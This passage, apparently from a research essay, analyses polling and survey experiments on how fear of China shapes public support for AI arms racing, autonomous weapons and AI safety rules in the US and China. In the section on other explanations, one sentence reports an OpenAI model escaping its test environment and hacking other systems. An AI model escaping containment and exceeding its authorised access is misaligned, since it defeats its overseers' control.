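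**Cooperation.** Fear of a rival should make people less willing to hold back, because it makes cheating seem more likely and more harmful. Inspections should bring back much of the lost support, especially among the most fearful. If fearful people reject a treaty with strong inspections as firmly as one with none, they are probably not playing a stag hunt. They may want to win, or they may see any agreement with an aggressor as weakness. People who fear the race itself should be more willing to cooperate. Reassurance means taking a step that requires sacrifice or can be checked, to show that a state does not mean to attack. It should reduce the other side's fear if the spiral model is right, but invite new demands if the deterrence model is right.

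**Safety rules.** The theory can predict either support for safety rules or opposition to them, because a rule that slows down one's own companies can look like protection or like a handicap. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and a follower whose enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If a law forces only the leader to be completely safe, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster then falls to about 20%, but the rival gets the AI.

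Citizens of the leading country then have to compare a 40% chance of their own side's success with an 80% chance of the rival's. The first is worth 0.4 to them and the second 0.8(1 − *e*), where *e* is their own enmity. The law therefore hurts people whose enmity is above 0.5 and benefits those below it. If the law bound both countries and both obeyed it, the leader would win with no risk of disaster, and both sides would be better off than in the race. Fear of a rival should therefore weaken support for rules that bind only one's own companies much more than support for rules that also bind the rival. Even one-sided rules should stay popular among people who worry more about AI than about the rival.

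## Do people react to a rival's AI as the theory predicts?

If fear of a rival adds to arms-race pressure, people should want their own country to build more AI when the rival gains ground. The poll result that comes closest to testing this is about weapons. Vigers and Lall report that in the 2025 Gallup-SCSP survey, 39% of Americans supported US development of autonomous weapons that use AI, and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% when Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first.

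Only the behaviour of other countries changes between the two questions, so the shift is evidence of reciprocity, which players in the stag hunt also show. Reciprocity here means building a weapon if others build it and holding back if they hold back.

Most people's answers did not depend on whether other countries had AI weapons, though. Assuming nobody turned against the weapons on hearing that others had them, 39% supported them in either case, 32% opposed them in either case, and 14% switched to supporting them. Gallup asked about "other nations" without naming China, so some respondents may have wanted the weapons because allies such as Britain or Israel had them. Axios's headline, however, was about people opposing AI weapons until China builds them.

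The result would be stronger if Gallup had put each question to a separate, randomly chosen group. People who hear both questions can tell that the second gives them a reason to change their mind, and they may change their answer because it seems expected. The second question also gives no reason to stay opposed, such as the chance that the weapon kills civilians by mistake.

People may also have changed their minds for reasons other than fear. They might think that restraint is pointless once others have abandoned it, or that a weapon is less shocking when many armies own it. Comparing people who consider a foreign AI attack very likely with everyone else would help separate these motives. Wanting to catch up is also milder than wanting to race, because a public that would support building a weapon only after others had done so could be content with a ban that everyone obeyed.

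### What changes minds about autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published a randomised test in 2016 in which some Americans gave their opinion of autonomous weapons without reading any arguments. Of these, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure, according to political scientist Charli Carpenter's critique, *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The shares nearly match Gallup's from nine years later, but Horowitz used volunteers who were easy to recruit, so the match may be partly luck.

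Other respondents first read about circumstances that made the weapons more or less useful. Some learned, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or worked better than the alternatives. Horowitz (2016) explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He makes a stronger claim about rivals in the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which quotes him as saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. But Gallup found that almost a third of Americans remained opposed even if other countries went first.

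Carpenter objected that Horowitz gave people only reasons to approve of the weapons. Nobody in his experiment read about robots that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He said he had left out scenarios in which they were worse because Carpenter's 2013 survey had already found most Americans opposed, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was.

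Carpenter wanted to learn what people think before any persuasion, while Horowitz tested how far persuasion could move them. Arms-race pressure depends on persuasion, so Horowitz's design suits the problem better. Carpenter's objection still matters, because voters in a real debate would hear about the weapons' failures as well as the enemy's progress.

Carpenter had also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Most supporters wanted to protect their own country's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. News of a rival's weapons gives supporters another reason but does not answer the moral objection. That may be why many of Gallup's respondents did not change their minds.

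Support for autonomous weapons can also rise without any rival. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment in which 999 Americans read one of five versions of a story about a UN-backed mission against insurgents. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one, and respondents said which they preferred. People generally disliked the autonomous drone, but when it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target, opinion moved quickly in its favour. Telling them that military leaders would be responsible for civilian deaths did not clearly increase support for it. If the finding about accuracy is right, better engineering could make these weapons popular even where people don't feel threatened by another country.

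Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment that varied both the enemy and the risk of error. Respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China read that the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons, while information about the risk of error changed opinion in similar ways in all four countries. This counts somewhat against the idea that hostile states create a special demand for military AI. But every respondent read about an enemy, and an aggressive state is not necessarily ahead in AI.

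### Security-dilemma thinking in both publics

A spiral also requires people on each side to miss how threatening their own country's defensive steps look from abroad. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested whether people make this mistake in parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in *World Politics* in 2024. The experiments were about the rivalry between the two countries, not AI.

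Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, but they have described the Chinese result in two ways. Kertzer writes in *Research*, a list of his publications, that the pattern is "especially pronounced among Chinese respondents". The journal abstract, reproduced on Quek's profile in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*, mentions both publics without ranking them. The abstract's more modest wording is safer to rely on. A stronger Chinese reaction would matter if Chinese officials shared it, because in Armstrong and colleagues' race model the follower's enmity limits how careful the leader can be.

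A further pair of experiments suggests that such thinking is hard to shift. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to make the security dilemma milder:

- whether weapons for attack can be told apart from weapons for defence
- how much the two economies depend on each other
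- the existence of nuclear weapons
- the fact that the dilemma works in both directions

None of these prompts easily reduced the perception of threat. This gives some reason to doubt Jervis's hope that telling defensive weapons from offensive ones would ease the security dilemma, but he was writing about real differences between weapons, which a few sentences in a survey cannot create. A respondent may accept that a missile shield would be less alarming if it were purely defensive and still doubt that the American or Chinese one is. The prompt about trade has a similar weakness, since people who have lived through a tariff war may see dependence on the other country as another danger.

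Bell and Quek take their findings as support for the view that the security dilemma is relatively intractable. That is a fair conclusion about reminders, which ask people to think again about what they already know. An inspection that revealed what the other side was building would give people new information, and might have more effect.

### When seeing the other side makes things worse

If misperception drives the spiral, people should calm down when they consider a situation as the other side sees it. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this remedy, which psychologists call perspective taking. It changed which policies people preferred, but it could often lead them to favour escalation over cooperation. According to the published abstract, perspective taking can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals.

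After observing the same action, some people who took the adversary's perspective wanted to escalate and others wanted to de-escalate, depending on what they already believed about the adversary (Landau-Wells, 2024, *Effort versus accuracy*). The pattern was generally the same whether people habitually considered other points of view or did so because researchers had asked them to.

If researchers ask two Americans to imagine how Beijing sees US warships near Taiwan, both may do so and still reach opposite conclusions, because they started with different beliefs about Chinese intentions. Someone who believes that China mainly wants to be secure might imagine its leaders feeling cornered and conclude that the ships should keep their distance, in line with the spiral model. Someone who believes that China wants to dominate Asia might imagine the same leaders looking for signs of weakness and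 conclude that the navy should send more ships, in line with the deterrence model.

People may also misjudge the other side. Landau-Wells tested this with 839 Americans and two domestic issues, climate change and illegal immigration. Half the sample said whether one of these issues threatened them and in what ways, such as physical harm or financial loss. The other half guessed how people who were concerned about the issue would answer. Those who also considered it dangerous guessed fairly well. The rest gave plausible answers less often than someone choosing at random would have, but their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones, so they were evidently trying but had a mistaken picture of the people concerned.

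The results depended on whether people agreed that the issue was dangerous. Thinking first about the emotions of those who felt threatened made no significant difference, and party and ideology did not explain the results either.

This is discouraging for rival nations, because disagreement about what is dangerous is the core of the security dilemma. An American who sees chip export controls as a sensible precaution may struggle to work out why they alarm people in China, even if he tries hard. The experiment did not involve a foreign adversary, though, and the task could be even harder between rivals because governments sometimes try to mislead each other.

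*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reused data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States and reached a more hopeful result. It found that perspective taking reduced people's preference for escalation, though only a limited part of the effect came from changing how they saw the security dilemma. Nationalism was a more consistent influence, with more nationalistic people favouring tougher policies, especially if they believed the other side had hostile intentions.

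The two findings can both be true, because the average can fall while some people become more hawkish. If 70% of respondents become 2 points less willing to escalate on a 100-point scale and 30% become 3 points more willing, the average falls by half a point (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5). A government worried about a crisis might care more about that 30% than about the average, if they are the people who march and write angry posts.

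*Patriotism or Pressure?* also simulates how the two countries might respond to each other. Moderate increases in nationalism made mutual escalation much more likely, and the hostility then sustained itself. These results depend on the simulations' assumptions, so they are a warning about what could happen but little evidence of how strongly real publics affect each other.

*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, reviews research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other and concludes that perspective taking can worsen security-dilemma thinking when people already feel very threatened. But a government that never considers its rival's view will misjudge that rival in other ways. Abbe recommends checking what one imagines about the other side against evidence of what it thinks, for example by learning its language or testing assumptions against new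 information. This advice suits analysts and officers but is less practical for voters, few of whom will learn Chinese.

### Snap judgements and feeling powerful

Most people answer polls quickly, which may make them more likely to favour standing firm. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy argue that people believe in deterrence by instinct, because standing firm and hitting back helped early humans discourage attackers and evolution made those responses intuitive. Careful thought tends to lead people towards diplomacy.

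Four studies support the argument. One was an experiment that put people under time pressure, and another surveyed people's styles of thinking. The other two were a text analysis of what American foreign-policy officials wrote during the Cold War and a case study of President Ronald Reagan. Only the experiment randomly varied how people thought, so it is the best evidence that haste makes people tougher. The historical studies suggest that the pattern extends beyond survey respondents.

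If they are right, a quick poll about a rival's AI will find more support for firmness than a long discussion would. This could be especially true of autonomous weapons, since Horowitz warns that people know little about them and may have no settled attitude to report. The tougher first answer could still be the one that matters politically if voters and leaders also react in haste during a crisis.

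Feeling powerful can also make people perceive more threat. In survey experiments in China and the United States, people who imagined leading a powerful country saw a neighbour seeking nuclear weapons as more threatening than people who imagined leading a weaker country did. Most theories of international relations assume the opposite, that stronger countries feel safer. The proposed explanation is that powerful people have less need to study others, so they rely more on intuition and existing beliefs. In the Chinese experiment, feeling powerful strengthened the effect of people's existing beliefs about aggressive intentions. In the American one, it made the situation seem more urgent and losses more painful.

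The same pattern appears among real decision-makers. Members of the Russian elite surveyed in 2020 were more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threats if they felt Russia's power was rising. In American diplomatic records from the Cold War, language suggesting a sense of power went together with language about threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The records are less conclusive than the experiments because officials who feel strong may just be freer to take on distant problems. Earlier experiments on military strength gave mixed results, and in one, people on the stronger side perceived less of a threat.

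These findings would add a second source of pressure to race on AI. Security-dilemma theory predicts that people will want to race when a rival catches up. If power also makes people see more threats, the public may support racing even when their country is ahead. A comfortable lead would then be less likely to give that country the patience to be careful.

The Chinese respondents who thought their economy was the stronger one were keener to limit American power. That fits this idea, but that poll does not show that a sense of power caused the attitude.

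### Provocation

A hostile act can move opinion more than the news that other nations have a weapon. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) had Americans read about a confrontation between US and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. In the control group, 40% were willing to use military force to back up American claims. The share was 64% among those who read about an attack on the US military. They would also accept more casualties, larger economic losses and a greater risk of war.

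The attack made fighting look more dangerous, so self-interest should have made people more cautious. Research on earlier wars found that American support for a military operation usually falls as casualties rise. Dafoe and colleagues call the opposite reaction "provocation".

An attack also reveals something about the attacker, so greater fear of China could explain the jump. To check, the researchers had respondents read about American and Chinese planes flying dangerously close together. In one version the planes nearly collided, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The two groups had similar beliefs about China's military strength and intentions, but those who read about the collision wanted more escalation and would accept higher economic costs.

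In another version, the pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm during a routine patrol. People who read this were no more willing to escalate than the control group, so a death increased willingness to escalate only when it happened in a confrontation.

The researchers think that honour, vengeance and reputation explain the reaction, though they could not fully separate them. Respondents ranked avoiding a deadly conflict as the most important consideration and punishing China much lower. But reading about the attack or the collision made punishing China and honouring the dead pilot more important to people, and the risk of war less important.

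The collision result complicates the idea that fear drives arms races. People became more hawkish even though they didn't see China as stronger or more hostile than the comparison group did. A survey that tracked only threat perception would have missed the rise in public pressure to escalate.

An accident between an American ship and a Chinese autonomous drone might provoke people in the same way. A computer attack that killed nobody might not, because most of the historical cases that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed, such as Pearl Harbor and the sinking of the USS *Maine*, centred on deaths. It is less certain how Americans would react if an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died. They might treat it as an attack, an accident or a crime, depending on what they heard about who was responsible.

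Chinese respondents also resist giving way under pressure. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested how a leader could make concessions in a territorial crisis without angering the public. Approval was higher than for a plain concession when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, cited the harm conflict would do to the country's development or accepted UN mediation. Approval was lower only when the leader backed down under American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks, according to the University of Hong Kong summary of the experiment.

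These reactions fit the spiral model but do not refute the deterrence model, because a leader may still decide that yielding is wiser than fighting and accept the loss of approval.

### From ordinary arms to AI

Gallup's question and the experiments on autonomous weapons are about AI, while the research on security-dilemma thinking, perspective taking, intuition, power and provocation is about ordinary armed forces, nuclear weapons or the rivalry between countries in general. A direct test of the prediction would have to vary what people read about a rival's progress with AI models, and none of these studies did so.

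Many of the scenarios were invented, but this is not a serious problem. Kertzer and four colleagues repeated a range of survey experiments in more and less abstract versions, and found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical substantially changed the results. Adding contextual detail did make the effects smaller. News about AI comes with plenty of detail about companies, prices, share values and jobs, so people may react to it less strongly than to a brief scenario about two warplanes.

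People have to see a rival's AI as a threat before they will react to it as they do to the rival's warplanes. A fighter jet is plainly a weapon, but a new Chinese model usually reaches Americans as a cheap or free product, as DeepSeek's chatbot did. The findings about ordinary arms would apply only if people heard about an advance, connected it with the Chinese state and believed it could harm them. An attack on the power grid would meet all these conditions, but a high score on a programming test might meet none of them and seems unlikely to trigger an instinct that evolved for dealing with attackers.

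For the theory to hold, people would also have to respond by wanting more AI. Dafoe and colleagues measured willingness to use force and bear its costs, which is different from willingness to build AI. After a Chinese cyberattack, an angry American might want sanctions or criminal charges but have no opinion about how fast American companies should train their next models. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, even support for military AI was more strongly associated with hopes for the technology than with fears of it.

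The reaction would also have to last, because an AI race goes on for years. These experiments mostly record what people think within minutes of reading something, as CISS did with its reports on trade. Anger over a single incident may fade before any government changes its budget. Suspicion seems more durable, since Bell and Quek ran their surveys more than three years apart and found no easy way to reduce it.

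## Does fear of a rival weaken support for safety rules?

Security-dilemma theory predicts that people who fear a rival will oppose safety rules that slow only their own country's companies, unless they fear AI more. American pollsters have often asked about this trade-off, but their questions differ in how much they emphasize China. Some don't mention China and only set safety against speed. Others list competition with China as one goal among several, or give it as a reason to move quickly. In the strongest versions, choosing safety means letting China take the lead. If fear of a rival weakens support for safety rules, support should fall as the questions put more emphasis on China.

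### Safety against speed alone

In the 2025 Gallup-SCSP survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep its rules on data security and AI safety, even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall report that 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents favoured keeping the rules.

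In the same survey, 85% agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have better AI than others. At least 59% of adults must therefore want both an American lead and rules that slow development. They could support both because the question about rules did not suggest that anyone would overtake the United States in the meantime.

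Other parts of the wording also made the rules easier to support. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which implies that they already exist, and keeping a rule is easier to support than creating one. The question also grouped data security with AI safety, so someone worried about stolen bank details had a reason to choose that option. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

The Quinnipiac University Poll used firmer wording in September 2026 and found an even larger majority. It asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% of adults were in favour and 9% against. The word "independent" probably helped, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Gallup's survey, too, more people wanted independent experts to test AI systems (72%) than wanted the government (48%) or the companies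 (37%) to do it. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

Voters also see AI regulation as urgent. In a Fox News survey reported by Balara (2026) in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters preferred candidates who favour stricter AI guardrails. A Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters want new regulations. These polls measure support for regulation, but not what people would give up for it.

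### China as one goal among several

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

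AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be to the government. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said the same of technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. So at least 3 in 10 adults must have rated human control, but not competition with China, as extremely or very important, while at most about 2 in 10 did the reverse.

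That ranking does not show which goals people would give up for others, though, because they rated each goal separately and could call all of them extremely important. Democrats and Republicans gave human control similar importance, but Republicans were more likely to stress competition. Republicans who rated both goals highly did not have to choose between them.

The result for competition is at least consistent with other evidence. In a Pew Research Center survey three months earlier, which also used a probability panel, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors and other creative workers, commissioned a poll that also found more support for guardrails than for the belief that America should lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The coalition's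 members have jobs to protect from AI, but AP-NORC had no such interest and found much the same.

### China as a reason to hurry

A December 2025 Fox News survey asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development. Men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over were more likely than others to choose speed, but majorities of every group chose caution. Although the question mentioned China, it did not present much of a trade-off, because caution is hard to oppose and voters could assume that the United States would stay ahead even if it were careful.

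The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that campaigns for more caution in AI development, found similar majorities in June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". But the careful approach meant withholding tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone who feared China had reason to choose either answer.

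The same poll asked whether the United States should build powerful AI quickly to outpace China, or use its advantage to stop any country from building it, through safety restrictions and tough testing. Half chose the restrictions, and 23% chose to outpace China. Here too, the safer option offered protection from China as well as from AI.

AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) allows a closer comparison. It gives the full results of a newer poll, which asked 1,007 likely voters two similar questions in a row in June 2026. The first mentioned leaders who wanted American companies to innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors". The second left out foreign competitors and mentioned only red tape and slower innovation.

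Voters chose a safety review over rapid development by 69% to 19% in the first question, and over light-touch oversight by 68% to 20% in the second. Among Republicans, the results were 62% to 23% and 64% to 24%. The mention of foreign competitors made no visible difference, but the first question also listed cyberattacks and bioweapons among the risks a review could catch, which may have offset any support lost to the competition argument. People who chose a safety review in the first question may also have chosen it in the second to be consistent.

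### A Chinese lead as the price

In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead in AI, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026). Swartz gives no exact shares, so the majority could be narrow. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, but those who wanted it may not have been a majority of Republicans.

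In March 2025, Change Research asked about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party supported them. If Republican support did weaken by 2026, the mention of China could be responsible, but so could other events in the intervening year. Most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted to preserve America's lead and slow down China's AI development, so indifference to the race does not explain their support for rules.

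A differently worded question produced no majority. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked in March 2026 whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or adopting strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Of those surveyed, 43% named limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33% named strict regulations, and 23% were not sure.

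*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises September 2026 results from the Politico Poll, in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. President Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

People can have reasons to risk extinction for the sake of a lead in AI. Some may take a "real possibility" to mean a one-in-a-hundred chance. Others may expect China to build the dangerous system if America does not, in which case slowing down would give up the lead without removing the danger. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a safety rule that binds only the leader can let the follower win.

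### Before and after

Only one of these polls asked the same people the same question before and after mentioning China. America's New Majority Project, which sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", ran the poll after the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. The poll probably dates from early in the public debate about AI, because the project presents the Blueprint as a possible model for future laws.

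At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After people had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell by 16 points to 50%, a loss of about a quarter of the original supporters. Support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points to 33%. Most of those who stopped supporting limits switched to supporting fast development rather than becoming undecided.

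Asking the same people twice avoids comparing different samples. But as with Gallup's two questions about autonomous weapons, respondents heard an argument for only one side and may have changed their answers to suit it.

### How far does support fall?

The table shows the forced choices for which pollsters published figures, starting with the mildest. The last column leaves out everyone who did not take a side, because some polls made it easier than others to avoid choosing.

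| Poll | Argument for speed | For safety | For speed | Safety share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Faster development | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Faster development | 86% | 9% | 91% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | about 80% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 78% |
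| America's New Majority Project, second answer | Keeping China from becoming world leader | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Strict rules might let China become world leader | 43% | 33% | 57% |

Among people who took a side, support for safety falls from about 90% to about 80% in questions where a rival is a reason to hurry, and to about 60% in questions where China might take the lead. The full drop of about 30 points is a poor measure of China's effect because the questions differ in many other ways. The 16-point drop in the before-and-after test is a better measure, though that test was old and one-sided.

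Safety beats speed in every row of the table, and support for speed never exceeds a third. In the last two rows, however, half of all respondents or fewer choose safety. Change Research found a majority for safety despite a similar trade-off, while the Politico Poll found a split. Public support for safety rules is therefore broad, but it is much more vulnerable to the argument that China would win than the 80% and 86% figures suggest.

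Support for safety rules starts slightly lower among Republicans, so it seems to have less room to fall before it drops below a majority. In Gallup's survey, 79% of them favoured rules when the question did not mention a rival. In AIPI's, 62% favoured a safety review over staying ahead of foreign competitors. When Change Research asked about rules that would let China take the lead, Swartz could say only that Republican supporters outnumbered opponents. In the before-and-after test, however, "New Majority" voters moved towards speed by 15 points, hardly more than the public as a whole.

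None of these polls compares the answers of people who fear China with those of people who do not. Someone could find the competition argument sensible without fearing China, or fear China and still want rules. The closest evidence is from America's New Majority Project's poll, in which 43% thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. Only 33% supported the fastest development, so at least 10% of respondents saw China as the greater risk but did not support the fastest development. Similarly, RAND found in 2025 that 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, while a far smaller share chose speed in each of these polls.

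Older Americans worry more about China, and in the Fox News survey they were more willing to forge ahead with AI. But in AIPI's survey, voters aged 65 and over supported a safety review most strongly, by 78% to 9%, compared with 55% to 28% among those under 35. They were also the most likely to want to keep AI from America's enemies (87%). Perhaps older voters saw AIPI's review as protection against foreign attacks, while the Fox News question presented speed as the protection.

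### Other explanations for the drop

Question wording explains some of the difference between polls. Change Research and Napolitan News Service polled less than a month apart, and both mentioned that China might take the lead, but Change Research found majority support for stricter rules and Napolitan found 43%. Napolitan asked which risk was bigger, and people can think a Chinese lead is the bigger risk but still prefer strict rules because they doubt the rules would cause it. Its question also contrasted "limited" with "strict" regulation, so people who wanted something in between had no good answer. That may be one reason 23% were unsure.

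Some people also reject the premise of a trade-off question. A science teacher from Utah told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why China's development of AI should stop Americans from being more humane about it. Someone like her may choose safety because she thinks there is no trade-off, so her answer is weak evidence of what she would choose if she believed there was one.

Sponsors' aims explain less of the difference between polls. SCSP wants the United States to compete harder, yet its survey with Gallup found one of the largest majorities for safety. AIPI wants more caution, but its 69% is lower than the shares found by Quinnipiac and Fox News. A Democratic and a Republican firm run the Fox News survey together. Sponsors' aims are easier to see in how they word questions and describe results. AIPI's question mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks in the case for review,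 and America's New Majority Project described its results as evidence that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions.

When Quinnipiac asked about AI without mentioning China, 77% of respondents wanted American companies to slow down or stop. Politico's respondents were split when the question presented falling behind China as a possible consequence. Both polls were published in September 2026 and found widespread alarm about AI, so their dates cannot explain the difference.

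Opinion about AI has shifted over time, but lately towards caution. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings about AI risk from company leaders such as Sam Altman did not persuade conservatives in focus groups in July and August 2026. The conservatives took the danger more seriously after hearing how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Events like this should raise support for safety rules, so they can't account for the lower figures in questions about a Chinese lead.

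Party cues are harder to rule out. Swartz notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make America lose its lead, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this as a central argument against regulation in the United States. In the two oldest polls, the parties hardly differed. In the New Majority poll, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported limits on rapid development, and in AIPI's 2024 poll, 75% of each party supported the careful approach. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in the later polls, by 9 points on rules in Gallup's 2025 survey and by 12 points on a safety review in AIPI's 2026 survey.

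These questions differ too much to show a trend. Still, Republicans may have learned from their leaders to see safety as conflicting with competition with China. Goddard's headline attributes polarisation to fears of China, but the Politico Poll can't show whether those fears drove it or whether Trump's voters took both the fear and the policy from him.

Cues can also make safety measures more popular among Republicans. AIPI told voters that the federal government had been working with AI companies to test models for national security risks. Republicans supported the testing by 65% to 18%, while Democrats supported it by only 56% to 28%. With a Republican in the White House, some Democrats probably disliked giving the government this power. When AIPI asked whether review should be voluntary or required, without mentioning the government's existing work, Democrats were again more likely to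 want it required (70%, against 62% of Republicans).

### Rules that become more popular

Fear of a rival can also create support for rules that keep AI from that rival. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, voters supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries by 64% to 16%, even when told that such limits could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries.

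Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support these export controls (72% against 61%), the reverse of the usual gap on AI rules. Older polls by AIPI show the same pattern. Corvino and Li note that in October 2023, 71% disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, including 78% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, including 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. Support for this kind of rule seems to have been fairly steady for more than two and a half years, through a change of president and several generations of AI models.

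Export controls cost American companies sales, but they do not require anyone to make a model safer. Rules against theft are closer to safety rules because they place a duty on developers. AIPI asked voters about requiring companies to protect powerful models with strong cybersecurity so that foreign governments could not obtain them. Voters favoured this by 70% to 14%, including 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats, although the question warned that the requirement could slow development. Republicans who are wary of slowing American companies for safety are evidently willing to do so to keep models from foreign governments.

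In a similar survey question about testing, voters supported, by 71% to 13%, a bill requiring safety tests before release, with 72% support in both parties. The question included an argument from the bill's supporters that it would "stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology". A formal safety review, which AIPI justified by comparing AI with other products that affect public safety, had slightly less support, at 65% to 19%. Mentioning the foreign threat may have increased support for the bill, but the two questions also differed in other ways, and AIPI did not vary the argument at random.

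An AIPI poll provides the most direct evidence that the China argument can work for rules as well as against them. AIPI asked whether voters cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, or about giving developers the freedom to innovate. Voters chose the first goal by 71% to 17%, with similar support among Democrats (77%) and Republicans (74%). Napolitan set fear of China against strict regulation, whereas AIPI set fear of enemies against developers' freedom, so an equally fearful voter could favour companies in one poll and restrictions in the other. However, AIPI did not specify which restrictions would follow, and "strategic advantage" can also be a reason to build faster.

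The Engagious focus groups suggest how fear of a rival affects conservatives' support for safety rules. Conservatives worried more than liberals that China and other countries would get hold of chips and use them against the United States. They distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures, such as government tests, a duty to report incidents, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and stronger export controls. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, though most of them favoured a binding international agreement. A few focus groups can show the reasoning behind these views but not how common they are.

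In the race model, a security rule that protects against theft could also make the leader safer. With a lead of 0.2 and a follower whose enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If the follower steals an AI model and halves the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. A company that can keep its models secret can therefore spend more time on testing.

Export controls might increase the lead too, but they are more likely to frighten the other side. Suppose they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 while the follower's enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The safety level is then 0.3/0.75, or 0.4, the same as before. This effect on enmity is a concern because 44% of respondents in the Chinese survey by CISS rated a technological blockade as a high or very high threat.

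### The same choice in China

No published survey appears to have asked people in China whether they would accept stricter AI rules at the cost of falling further behind the United States. The closest evidence is Corvino and Li's April 2024 survey of students, in which 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and only 6% disagreed. But 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in the development of large AI systems, while 35% supported one.

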